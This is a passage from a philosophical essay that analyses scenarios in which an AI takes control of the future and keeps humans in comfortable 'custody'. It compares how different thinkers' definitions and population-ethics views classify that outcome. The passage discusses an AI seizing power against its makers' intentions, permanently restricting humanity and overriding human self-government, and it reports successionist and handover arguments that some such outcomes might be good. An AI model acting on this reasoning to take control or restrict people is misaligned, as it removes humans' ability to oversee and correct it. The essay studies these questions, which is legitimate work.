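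People under custody needn't live shallow lives, because the AI's rules leave them free to fall in love, bring up children, write symphonies and argue about local politics. Nesov gives a reason to think that a ruling AI with even a little concern for humans might treat them well. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes that people find useful, but a technologically mature AI would have no use for humans, so it wouldn't put them through any such process. Once it had set aside resources for them, using those resources well would take very little more. Anyone who judges a society by its members' lives should therefore conclude that comfortable custody isn't a dystopia.

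The answer changes if custody is compared with what humanity could have achieved. The EA Forum's entry on Ord's dystopias describes a world in which everyone permanently enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged people in the richest countries today. Under classical utilitarianism, even that world may count as a dystopia, because a world designed to produce as much positive experience as possible would be enormously better. Custody offers a billion people health and safety, which is less than that world offers everyone, so it may count as a dystopia on the same view.

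This comparison again depends on who belongs to humanity. The AI might build those far better worlds itself, and then someone would have achieved the value that humans missed. Greaves reads Ord's "humanity" as shorthand for something like Earth-originating intelligent life, based on Ord's own explanation of the word. But that broad meaning doesn't fit Ord's discussion of AI. He writes that the system would want to "wrest control of the future from humanity", and an AI that was part of humanity could only take control from some other part of it. Here he must mean human beings, or at any rate human beings and the successors they would accept. If we use the narrower meaning throughout, custody destroys most of humanity's potential no matter what the AI does with the galaxies.

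Even the type of dystopia is unclear, because Ord's types depend on who wants the outcome. When people hate custody and only the AI wants it, the dystopia is enforced if the AI counts as one of those living under it and undesired if it doesn't. If people are grateful for custody, the dystopia is desired.

The table shows where full custody falls in each scheme, including the graphs of civilization's size that Baum and colleagues drew.

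| Scheme | Counting only the humans | Counting the AI's civilization too |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Crunch | Shriek if it is a very narrow part of what is desirable, otherwise no category |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Plateau, unless suffering has become rare | Posthumanity |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Flawed realization if the AI uses its power badly, otherwise no existential catastrophe |
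| Ord | Unrecoverable dystopia, if value is judged against what was achievable | Unrecoverable dystopia only if the AI's civilization is also nearly worthless |
| Baum and colleagues | Roughly a status quo trajectory | Astronomical trajectory |
| Greaves | Existential catastrophe, if humans on Earth achieve only a small part of the value expected | Depends on how well the beings in the AI's civilization live |

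The last row holds only if custody will very probably never end, since a good enough chance of recovery would change the result. Greaves's own formula belongs in the right-hand column because she includes everyone whose existence depends on humanity's future.

### Who controls the future?

Some writers on AI avoid most of these difficulties by asking whether humans have permanently lost control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a six-step argument and gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones. In the last step, he estimates a 95% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems sought power that nobody meant them to have and left practically everyone permanently powerless.

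Carlsmith's 95% is very close to certainty, but he still treats whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate step, rather than making it one by definition. The other 5% must cover futures in which humans permanently lose power but things still turn out well enough. Because he multiplies the six probabilities together, replacing 95% with 50% would cut his final estimate of the risk roughly in half.

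Carlsmith's figure covers every kind of permanent disempowerment that begins with AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions, including those in which everybody dies, so it isn't an estimate for comfortable custody. If most such takeovers are lethal or cruel, someone could give 95% for the whole group and a much lower figure for the few that leave people healthy and safe.

Humans might also lose control without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for work has stayed around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the income, and firms have less reason to make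 what people want. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to voters. The companies can use their wealth to influence the law in ways that make them wealthier.

Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines can outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through investments or a universal basic income, but nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them.

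Relative disempowerment, like custody, leaves people comfortable, but it involves no prohibitions and possibly no ruler. Anyone is free to study physics or design a starship, though hardly any of the world's resources will go toward building it. If "humanity" is defined as broadly as Bostrom defines it, relative disempowerment needn't involve stagnation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this outcome would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources toward ends of its choosing. People would lose both the choice of ends and the ability to achieve them. If the machines happened to spend everything on exactly what people would have chosen, but never asked them, only the choice would be lost. Someone who thinks that is a small loss values control mainly for its results.

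Nesov, by contrast, measures disempowerment by how much of the universe's matter and energy humanity will get. He thinks superintelligent systems will govern any future humanity has, whether they take over or people succeed perfectly in building AI that serves their interests, so the presence of a superior governor can't distinguish a disaster from a success. In his view, such a governor needn't coerce anybody, just as the laws of physics don't coerce the people who obey them.

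Nesov estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If humanity gets only a sliver of them, its members can never grow to the level of the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. Long after the stars have gone out, humanity's resources would begin to run low, and people would have to shrink their civilization or end it.

### Is control worth having for its own sake?

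A critic can reply to all three that control matters only for its results. People with complete control of the galaxies might use them for wars or endless torture, while another civilization might do wonderful things there without consulting them. If the second future is better, the critic says, it can't be an existential catastrophe merely because people weren't in charge.

This reply is compatible with control being very useful. People who control their affairs can correct a mistake once they notice it. An AI that has taken over may never correct its own, and if it took over against its makers' wishes, its aims probably differ from theirs. Permanent loss of control is therefore strong evidence that most of the possible value will be lost. Carlsmith's 95% seems best read as a prediction about what such AIs would do with the world.

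Other evidence can outweigh this, however. Someone who learned that the AI was filling the galaxies with happy, free and varied lives would have to lower the estimate considerably, unless control is also valuable in itself.

Many people think that making one's own decisions has some value apart from its effect on well-being. If a guardian made all the important decisions for a competent woman of forty, and she became healthier and richer because the guardian chose better than she would, most of us would still want the guardianship to end. Greaves also allows that a large enough loss of some value other than well-being could in principle be an existential catastrophe.

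But for the takeover to be an existential catastrophe, control must have enough value of its own to make up most of the value of a free and flourishing future. Let that future be worth 1, and let c be the share of its value that lies in human self-government itself. If humanity could have counted on that future, and the AI achieves everything in it except self-government, the loss is c. So c must exceed 50% or 90%, depending on which of Greaves's thresholds is used.

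The requirement is stricter if the free future was uncertain. If humanity had an even chance of reaching it and would otherwise have got nothing of value, the expected value before the takeover was 0.5. The AI's future is worth 1 − c, so the expected loss is c − 0.5, and c must exceed 75% or 95%, depending on the threshold. Someone who thinks self-government makes up a tenth of what is good about a future would regard this takeover as both a large improvement in expected value and a serious wrong.

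A person can reject this way of counting by holding that no amount of well-being makes up for the loss of self-government. They can then say that custody destroys humanity's future, however splendid the AI's civilization is. But they must also accept some hard comparisons, such as preferring a free humanity that struggles on for a thousand years to a contented one that lives under custody for a billion.

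### The milder variants

In the solar-system variant, humans can become posthuman, so the case is no longer a crunch, though it may be a shriek. Under the 2013 scheme, they can apparently also reach maturity, at least if maturity requires having the best feasible methods but not having them everywhere.

An AI could allow this at little risk to itself. Nesov points out that technologically mature civilizations have no technological advantage over one another at their borders. A mature AI could likewise let humans match all its techniques and rely on the resources of its billions of galaxies to keep them within their own territory.

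So even counting only the humans, this case is a flawed realization rather than permanent stagnation, if it is an existential catastrophe at all. Full custody is permanent stagnation however well people live, but calling a future a flawed realization requires judging that the humans have achieved only a small part of the possible value. If the four billion galaxies have a hundred billion stars each, the solar system has one star out of 400 billion billion. The loss is nearly total if value rises in proportion to resources, but there is no catastrophe if one solar system of long-lived, brilliant and happy people comes close to the best possible future.

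In the dangerous-technology variant, people could still reach maturity if the AI forbade only engineered plagues. If it also forbade advanced AI, self-replicating machines and very large sources of energy, they would probably fall far short. A ban prevents maturity if it keeps a civilization from coming "close" to the feasible maximum, but Bostrom doesn't say how close that is.

The variant also doesn't specify whether people may settle other stars. If the AI has already taken them all, humans have no more room than in the solar-system variant, however few things it bans. The next table therefore counts only the humans and assumes that, in the variant that bans plagues, they can still settle a good part of the galaxies.

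| | Full custody | Confined to the solar system | Ban on engineered plagues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Crunch | Shriek, if one solar system is a very narrow part of what is desirable | No existential catastrophe |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Plateauing | Flawed realization, if one solar system offers only a small part of the possible value | No existential catastrophe |
| Can humans remove the AI? | No | No | No |

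The bottom row shows a problem with defining control by who has final authority. Humans could never remove the AI in any of the three cases, but it would be strange to call people who settle galaxies and run nearly all of their own affairs disempowered just because they aren't allowed to breed plagues. Kulveit and colleagues' definition handles this better, since those people still command enormous resources and influence most outcomes. But that definition makes control a matter of degree, so it needs a threshold for how much control people must lose to count as disempowered.

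Losing final authority to an AI is still a risk, because an AI that humans can never overrule may add to its list of bans. People can reasonably call the plague ban harmless today while refusing to rely on the AI's future conduct.

### Four people, two worlds

In one version of full custody the AI wastes the galaxies, and in another it fills them with excellent lives. People's lives on Earth are identical in both. Four observers who know all the facts could classify the two worlds as follows.

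| What the observer cares about | The AI wastes the galaxies | The AI fills the galaxies with excellent lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's well-being, whoever they are | Existential catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |
| Human well-being, and as much of it as possible | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| Human self-government above everything else | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
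| A decent life for the people on Earth, with little added by more people elsewhere | No existential catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |

The second and third observers agree about full custody but may disagree about the solar-system variant. That variant still denies humans nearly all the resources they might have used, which matters most to the second observer. The third may find it tolerable if the AI leaves people to govern themselves within the solar system.

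At least if the AI isn't part of humanity, people in its custody have permanently stagnated by Bostrom's 2013 definition. The fourth observer can accept that description and still deny that the case is a catastrophe. Calling it "permanent stagnation" won't change her mind, because she disagrees with Bostrom about the value of what lies beyond the Earth.

For the first observer, the answer depends entirely on what the AI does with the galaxies. People in custody might never find out, because they cannot leave the Earth or build instruments to see for themselves, and would have to rely on what the AI told them.

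## How much value would be lost under AI custody?

If value is proportional to the number of good lives, custody loses almost all the value humanity could have had but is still far better than extinction. Other ethical views put the loss anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything, and a few imply that painless extinction would be better than life in custody. The calculations in this section assume that the AI never releases anyone. Until later in the section, they also ignore whatever the AI builds elsewhere.

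### Adding up all good lives

The total view in population ethics adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives three estimates of how many lives that sum could include, all meant as lower bounds.

The first is for a humanity that never leaves Earth. If the planet can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives, or 10¹⁸ life-years.

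The second adds space travel but keeps people biological. Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, and gets 10³⁴ life-years for the reachable universe.

The third estimate assumes that most future minds run on computers. Bostrom borrows the futurist Robert Bradbury's figure that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second with very efficient computers. He assumes that a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. If stars last 5 billion years on average, each could support 5×10³⁴ life-years, for a total of 10⁵⁴.

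Full custody has the same population and duration as the first estimate. Someone who thinks humanity would never have left the Earth or moved into computers should therefore conclude that custody does not reduce the number of lives, though it may make them worse. The loss appears only under the second and third estimates, where custody keeps 10⁻¹⁶ of the biological future and 10⁻³⁶ of the digital one.

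| Future | Life-years | Share of the largest future |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Full custody | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Biological people on habitable planets everywhere | 10³⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One star with mature technology | 5×10³⁴ | 5×10⁻²⁰ |
| The reachable universe with mature technology | 10⁵⁴ | 1 |

These figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude without changing much. If a brain needed a thousand times as much computing as Bostrom assumes, custody would keep 10⁻³³ of the largest future instead of 10⁻³⁶. The most important assumption is that a simulated brain would have experiences. If it wouldn't, the digital minds add nothing and the biological estimate applies.

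### How much of the loss comes from each ban?

Custody confines people to one planet and freezes their technology. Bostrom's figures allow us to separate these two losses.

A single star supports 5×10³⁴ life-years, so a future of 10⁵⁴ life-years requires 2×10¹⁹ stars. The last section's rough count of reachable stars was twenty times higher, but the difference hardly matters here. Confining a technologically mature humanity to one star divides its future by 2×10¹⁹. Freezing its technology as well reduces the life-years that star supports from 5×10³⁴ to 10¹⁸, a further factor of 5×10¹⁶. Together, the two restrictions shrink humanity's future by a factor of 10³⁶.

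Nearly all of the second factor comes from population. A mature civilization could run 10²⁵ minds around the Sun at once, which is 10¹⁶ times the 10⁹ people possible under custody. The remaining factor of five comes from time, since in these estimates a star lasts five times as long as the Earth stays habitable.

The two bans seem to reduce the number of future life-years by about the same factor, but almost all of the value depends on lifting both. If the AI lifted only the ban on technology, people would gain about 5×10³⁴ life-years. If it lifted only the ban on travel, and biological people could somehow spread to every habitable planet, they would gain about 10³⁴. Lifting both would gain them 10⁵⁴. It therefore makes little sense to ask which ban did most of the damage.

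The solar-system variant, in which humans may develop freely but must stay near the Sun, is worth 5×10³⁴ life-years. That is 5×10¹⁶ times as much as full custody and five times as much as Bostrom's whole biological universe. But it is only 5×10⁻²⁰ of the largest future, so on the total view it is still a nearly complete loss. In the earlier worked example, humanity's prospects were worth half of the best future, so at the 90% threshold custody stopped counting as an existential catastrophe once it was worth 5% of the best future. Allowing people a few more stars wouldn't change the verdict, because the AI would have to give them a billion billion stars to reach 5%.

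The dangerous-technology variant can lose a surprising amount of value. An AI might allow everything, including settlement of the galaxies, except digital minds, perhaps because one of them could improve itself and seize power. By Bostrom's figures, that ban would reduce humanity's potential future from 10⁵⁴ life-years to 10³⁴.

### Is custody nearly as bad as extinction?

Bostrom wrote that other existential catastrophes are of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. On the total view, this is plainly true if we measure seriousness by the share of the future's value that is lost, because custody would preserve only one part in 10³⁶ of what extinction would destroy.

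But custody contains 10¹⁶ more lives than immediate extinction, over a million times the number of people alive today. If those lives are good, replacing extinction with custody would do far more good than anyone has ever done. Yet under maxipok, both outcomes count equally as failures.

The share lost matters when people choose between gambles. Someone who cares only about total value should be indifferent between certain custody and a gamble that has a 10⁻³⁶ chance of producing the largest future, the same as winning a one-in-a-million lottery six times in a row, and otherwise kills everyone. If engineers could give an AI that would otherwise kill humans a crude instruction to keep them alive, but doing so lowered the chance of the largest future by 10⁻³⁰, then on the total view they should leave the instruction out, because the lost chance is worth a million times as much as custody.

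Most people would think those engineers had gone mad. That reaction doesn't refute the total view of value on its own, since one could hold that view and still refuse to gamble on tiny probabilities. But it shows that the phrase "comparable seriousness" can do harm if readers take it as advice about what to do when extinction is the likely alternative. If the only options are custody and extinction, the size of the missing future is irrelevant to the choice, because neither option contains it.

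A more direct objection to the total view is the repugnant conclusion: the view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population whose lives are wonderful. If each life-year in the digital future were worth only a trillionth of a life-year in custody, the digital future would still be worth 10²⁴ times as much as custody. Yet a person might reasonably prefer a billion years of friendship, music and good health on one planet to a universe full of minds that feel only faint contentment. Defenders of the total view mostly reply that our intuitions are unreliable for numbers this large, and that a flourishing civilization would have no reason to create lives with so little value.

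### When survival adds lives that are not good

If lives under custody are not worth living, custody is worse than extinction rather than better. The enormous length that makes comfortable custody valuable would make miserable custody much worse than extinction, because it would mean ten million billion bad lives instead of none.

Health and safety don't guarantee good lives. An AI whose only aim was to keep people safe might restrain anyone who tried to climb a mountain, and might prevent suicide for as long as the planet lasted. Or it might keep people unconscious in sealed containers because they were easiest to protect that way. They would be alive and physically healthy, but on any view that values only experiences, they would be no better off than if humanity had died out.

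Uncertainty about the quality of life can reverse the ranking. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the average life under custody is worth 1 unit and a 20% chance that it is worth −5. The expected value of each life is then −0.2, so on the total view extinction is better, even though custody would probably turn out well.

Critical-level theories set a stricter standard than a life worth living. As Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous writer who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, describes them in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an extra happy life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. If the level is 5 and people in custody have lives worth 4, each life subtracts 1 from the value of the world. With 10¹⁶ such lives, custody scores −10¹⁶, and painless extinction is better, even though all of those people are glad to be alive.

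This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it has an implication that few people drawn to the theory will want to accept. With the same critical level, creating a trillion people whose lives are worth −1,000 scores about −10¹⁵, so a critical-level theorist would have to prefer creating a trillion people in agony to creating ten million billion who are moderately happy.

### If only existing people count

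Many people don't regard the absence of 10⁵² possible lives as a loss to anyone. On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist can't be worse off, so the loss under custody falls on those alive when it begins.

Their loss could still be large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence from a person-affecting stance, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is ordinary mortality. In a simple version of his model, people who stopped ageing could expect to live about 1,400 years. Someone with forty years left would then gain years on average even if building superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing them, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

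A woman who is forty when custody starts gets sixty more years if the AI keeps her healthy until she is a hundred. If humanity would otherwise have learned to stop ageing in time for her, that is about 4% of the years she could have had. If not, she may lose hardly any years under custody, and its protection may even give her some extra ones. So on this view, the size of the loss depends on how medicine would have developed over the next few decades, and the galaxies are irrelevant. Either way, she does better under custody than if she had died on the first day.

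Bostrom's models also include considerations such as differences in quality of life and extra weight for people who are worse off, and he finds that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In a reply under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum version of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this stance is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately for that reason.

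If counting expected years justifies the surgery, it equally justifies killing 97% of people outright to give the other 3% their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject that, so a sensible person-affecting view also needs some account of fairness or rights.

The hardest problem for these views is what Parfit called the non-identity problem, which concerns people born later. A takeover changes who meets whom, and within a few generations no one in custody would have existed without it. Their lives are good, so if we compare whole histories, the takeover harmed only the first generation or two, and the people who live under the ban in the year 500,000 have no complaint about how it began.

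People living under AI custody do have a complaint about the present, because the AI could lift the ban at any time and doesn't, and people then alive would be better off if it did. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore say that the AI wrongs every generation, even though the original takeover did not make most of them worse off. This seems to me the best way for such a view to explain what is wrong with custody, but it treats the loss as a very long series of ordinary losses instead of a single enormous one.

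Greaves notes that person-affecting views make it less clear how bad premature extinction is. They also make it less clear how extinction compares with custody. Suppose the AI let everyone alive finish a comfortable life but prevented them from having children. A strict person-affecting view would give little reason to prefer a billion more years of custody to this, apart from what childlessness and the end of humanity would mean to the last generation.

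### Average views

Another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to value average welfare instead of total welfare. The number of people then doesn't matter, so custody would reduce value only by lowering the average quality of life.

An average over everyone who ever lives includes the roughly hundred billion people who have already died, many of them young. Suppose their lives were worth 2 units on average, lives in custody are worth 10, and lives in a flourishing free civilization would be worth 50. If humanity dies out now, the average stays at about 2. Custody lasts so long that the people living in it far outnumber everyone who came before, which raises the average to almost exactly 10. Custody therefore achieves 8 of the 48 units of possible improvement, or about 17%.

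Those numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Custody preserves nearly all the value if present-day comfort is already close to the best life a human being can have, but very little if enhanced minds would have experiences we can't imagine. In both cases custody is better than extinction if it meets the easy condition that people under it live better than people have lived so far.

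But the average view gives strange answers about how many people there should be. It implies that an AI that kept ten thousand blissful people would have done better than one that kept a billion slightly less blissful ones. Parfit also objected in *Reasons and Persons* that, on this view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Worse, if everyone so far had suffered terribly, an AI that added millions of people and kept them in slightly less misery would raise the average, which the view counts as an improvement.

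### What if each extra life adds less?

Perhaps more good lives always make the future better, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A simple model is logarithmic, so multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds the same amount of value. Custody contains 10¹⁶ lives, and the largest future contains 10⁵² (10⁵⁴ life-years at a hundred years per life). On this scale their values are 16 and 52, so custody keeps about 31% of the possible value. The solar-system variant keeps about 63%.

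That figure makes custody look tolerable, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Counting life-years gives a different share from counting lives, even when both methods compare the same two futures.

| What we take the logarithm of | Custody | Largest future | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future seconds of life | 25.5 | 61.5 | 41% |
| Future life-years | 18 | 54 | 33% |
| Future lives | 16 | 52 | 31% |
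| Future lives, in billions | 7 | 43 | 16% |
| All lives, past and future, compared with extinction now | 5 | 41 | 12% |

In the last row, the total under extinction is the hundred billion lives already lived. The scores for custody and the largest future show how many times that total must be multiplied by ten to reach theirs.

The choice of scale can change whether custody counts as an existential catastrophe. If humanity's prospects before custody were worth half as much as the best future, custody that keeps at least 25% of the best future's value is not an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. By that test, custody is a catastrophe only in the last two rows. So it isn't enough to say that value has diminishing returns. One also has to say where they begin, and in a logarithmic function the choice of units implicitly sets that point.

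Moorhouse and MacAskill find views on which returns diminish but never run out less plausible than views on which value has an upper limit. The same difficulty is easier to see with a limit, because the loss under custody depends on how high the limit is. If a few trillion good lives came close to it, humanity under custody would reach that point within the first million years, and settling the stars would add almost no value. If only a galaxy of people could come close to it, custody would lose nearly as much of the possible value as it does on the total view.

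### When suffering counts for more

Greaves observes that people who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think early human extinction would be bad. Custody is a useful test of these views because suffering continues under it for a billion years, though at a modest level.

Suppose that a typical life in custody contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and that each unit of suffering counts as much as 30 units of happiness. The life then scores 100 − 150, or −50. Most of us would envy such a life, but with this weighting, 10¹⁶ of them would make custody much worse than painless extinction.

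A better future might still be good on the same view. If advanced medicine cut suffering to 1 unit a life, each life would score +70, and a future with 10⁵² of them would be extremely good. The ban on development would then have held humanity at a level where its existence was bad on balance, just short of the level where it became good, which is worse than reducing the value of a good future.

On the strictest version, only suffering counts, so extinction is the best outcome for humanity. Custody may be the next best, because it confines people to one planet. A future with 10³⁶ times as many lives would contain more suffering than custody unless the average life contained at most 10⁻³⁶ as much. This version also implies that a painless end to everything would be better than a paradise in which one person had a headache, which hardly anyone can accept.

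Animals affect the comparison on less extreme views too. Baum and colleagues' figure for animals slaughtered in 2012 is nearly ten per person alive that year. If people in custody ate meat at the same rate, about 10¹⁹ animals would die over the billion years, roughly a thousand for every human life. Whether custody was better than extinction might then depend mainly on how those animals lived. An AI that could run a planet could presumably grow meat without animals, but the custody case doesn't require it to care about them.

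### The value of the AI's own civilization

The discussion so far has assumed that the rest of the universe has no value. This is a drastic assumption on the total view, because the AI controls 2×10¹⁹ stars and humans have only one planet.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity has been gaining momentum, and calls the idea's supporters "AI successionists". Some of them explicitly oppose harming people but are willing to see humanity replaced.

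Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to build AI that tries to do what people want), considered how much of the value lost to an unaligned AI might be recovered through what the AI itself went on to do. He mainly had in mind what such an AI would do with the other stars and galaxies, so his question fits custody well. He said that if forced to guess he would say 25%, though more thought might move his estimate to 0% or above 90%.

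Christiano distinguishes between an AI having experiences that matter morally, which would make it wrong to mistreat, and an AI wanting things whose achievement would make the universe good. The second matters far more for the long-run future, because a conscious AI that enjoyed its work could still use whole galaxies for something worthless. People who sympathize with AI tend to picture it as humanity's children, making their own strange art. Christiano thinks it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading between the stars in pursuit of some descendant of profit.

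His standard for a "good successor" is also high. He would rather hand control to such an AI than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a good successor must achieve at least 90% of the value an aligned AI would. Even then, he would prefer to build an aligned AI, because people who keep control can think for longer before making an irreversible choice.

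His 25% guess would greatly change the assessment of custody. On the total view, the humans on Earth contribute only 10⁻³⁶ of the value of the largest future, which is negligible if a quarter of the value survives elsewhere. In the worked example, the expected value would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. That is a 50% loss, exactly on the 50% threshold and well short of the 90% one.

However, the guess covers unaligned AI in general, and an AI that spares humans isn't typical. It might spare them out of a broader concern for other beings, which would justify a higher figure. It might equally be following one narrow rule about humans while its other aims are worthless.

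*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people undervalue futures with unaligned AIs because they imagine a stereotypical machine that turns everything into paperclips. AIs that people build and train to be useful needn't have such alien aims. According to the essay, a key question is whether unaligned AIs would be less likely than aligned ones to be conscious or to create conscious beings, and there are considerations on both sides. It tentatively concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain on the total view and could be neutral. The work is much more clearly beneficial if the goal is to preserve the human species or help people who exist now. This distinction matters for custody because the AI has already preserved the species, but what it will do with the rest of the universe remains in doubt.

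Without an answer about consciousness, we can't tell whether the total value would be positive or negative. An AI indifferent to welfare might build workers that feel pain if pain were an efficient way to control them. If one part in 10³⁰ of the galaxies' computing went to minds in agony, they would suffer 10²⁴ life-years of it, a million times as many as all the life-years on Earth under custody. The outcome as a whole could then be far worse than extinction, even if the humans were perfectly happy. If those minds were joyful instead, they would have a million times as many life-years of joy as there are life-years on Earth.

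Bentham's Bulldog goes further than Christiano and argues that people should deliberately hand most important decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics and revise their values. The essay compares three futures. In the best, someone optimizes the world according to the correct values. In the second, AIs pursue a compromise among reasonable moral theories, which Bentham's Bulldog guesses would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best. In the third, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge, nobody optimizes for anything in particular, and the estimated value is less than a tenth of the second's.

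If those guesses are right, humanity by itself was heading for under 1% of the best future's value, and a morally thoughtful custodian could do several times better. The takeover might even be one of the "existential eucatastrophes" described earlier. These conclusions depend heavily on the guesses, which in turn depend on the hard-to-check claim that AIs would find better answers to moral questions than people would, and would act on them.

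Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, a record of good decisions when less is at stake, and a willingness to change their values for good reasons. The AI in the custody case took control without permission and never relaxes its rules, so it would also fail these tests. Even an AI that sincerely pursued the good might not reassure everyone. On a critical-level theory, a universe that looked ideal on the total view could be bad if the AI filled it with huge numbers of lives below the critical level.

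### If we don't know which view is right

Few people are certain about population ethics. One response is to multiply the value at stake on each view by the probability that the view is correct. The total view then almost always determines the result. For a person who gives it a 1% chance of being correct, 10⁵² expected life-years are still at stake in the galaxies, far more than is at stake for a few billion existing people on a person-affecting view.

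Bentham's Bulldog suggests a moral parliament instead, in which each theory gets seats in proportion to its support and the delegates bargain. In the essay's example, the total view holds 50% of the seats, a person-affecting view 30%, and critical-level views 20%.

Such a parliament could reach a bargain quite easily because its members want different things. Person-affecting delegates want long, healthy and free lives for people who exist, while the others care mostly about what happens across 2×10¹⁹ stars. The essay proposes such a division, in which present human values govern the nearby region of space and AIs use distant regions to maximize value. If humans were given the Sun, delegates who hold the total view would give up one star in 2×10¹⁹.

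This makes the bans in full custody hard to justify as a compromise. On Bostrom's figures, letting humans use mature technology around their own star would multiply their future by 5×10¹⁶ and take practically nothing from anyone else. Unless the technology posed a real danger to others, hardly any of these views would give the AI a reason to refuse. The main exceptions are views on which more human life would be bad.

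The table gives the verdicts on full custody. Except in the last row, it leaves out the AI's civilization.

| View | Share of the best future kept | Compared with immediate, painless extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, biological people only | 10⁻¹⁶ | Better by 10¹⁶ lives, if the lives are good |
| Total view, including digital minds | 10⁻³⁶ | Better by 10¹⁶ lives, if the lives are good |
| Critical-level | Tiny, or less than nothing | Worse if lives fall below the level |
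| Person-affecting | About 4% for a forty-year-old who would have stopped ageing | Better for people alive at the start |
| Average | 17% in the example | Better if people live better than their ancestors did |
| Logarithmic | 12% to 41%, depending on the units | Better, if the lives are good |
| Upper limit, set low | Nearly all | Much better, if the lives are good |
| Only suffering counts | Does not apply, since the best future is an empty one | Worse |
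| Total view, including the AI's civilization | 25% on Christiano's guess, and possibly 0% or over 90% | Depends almost entirely on the AI's civilization |
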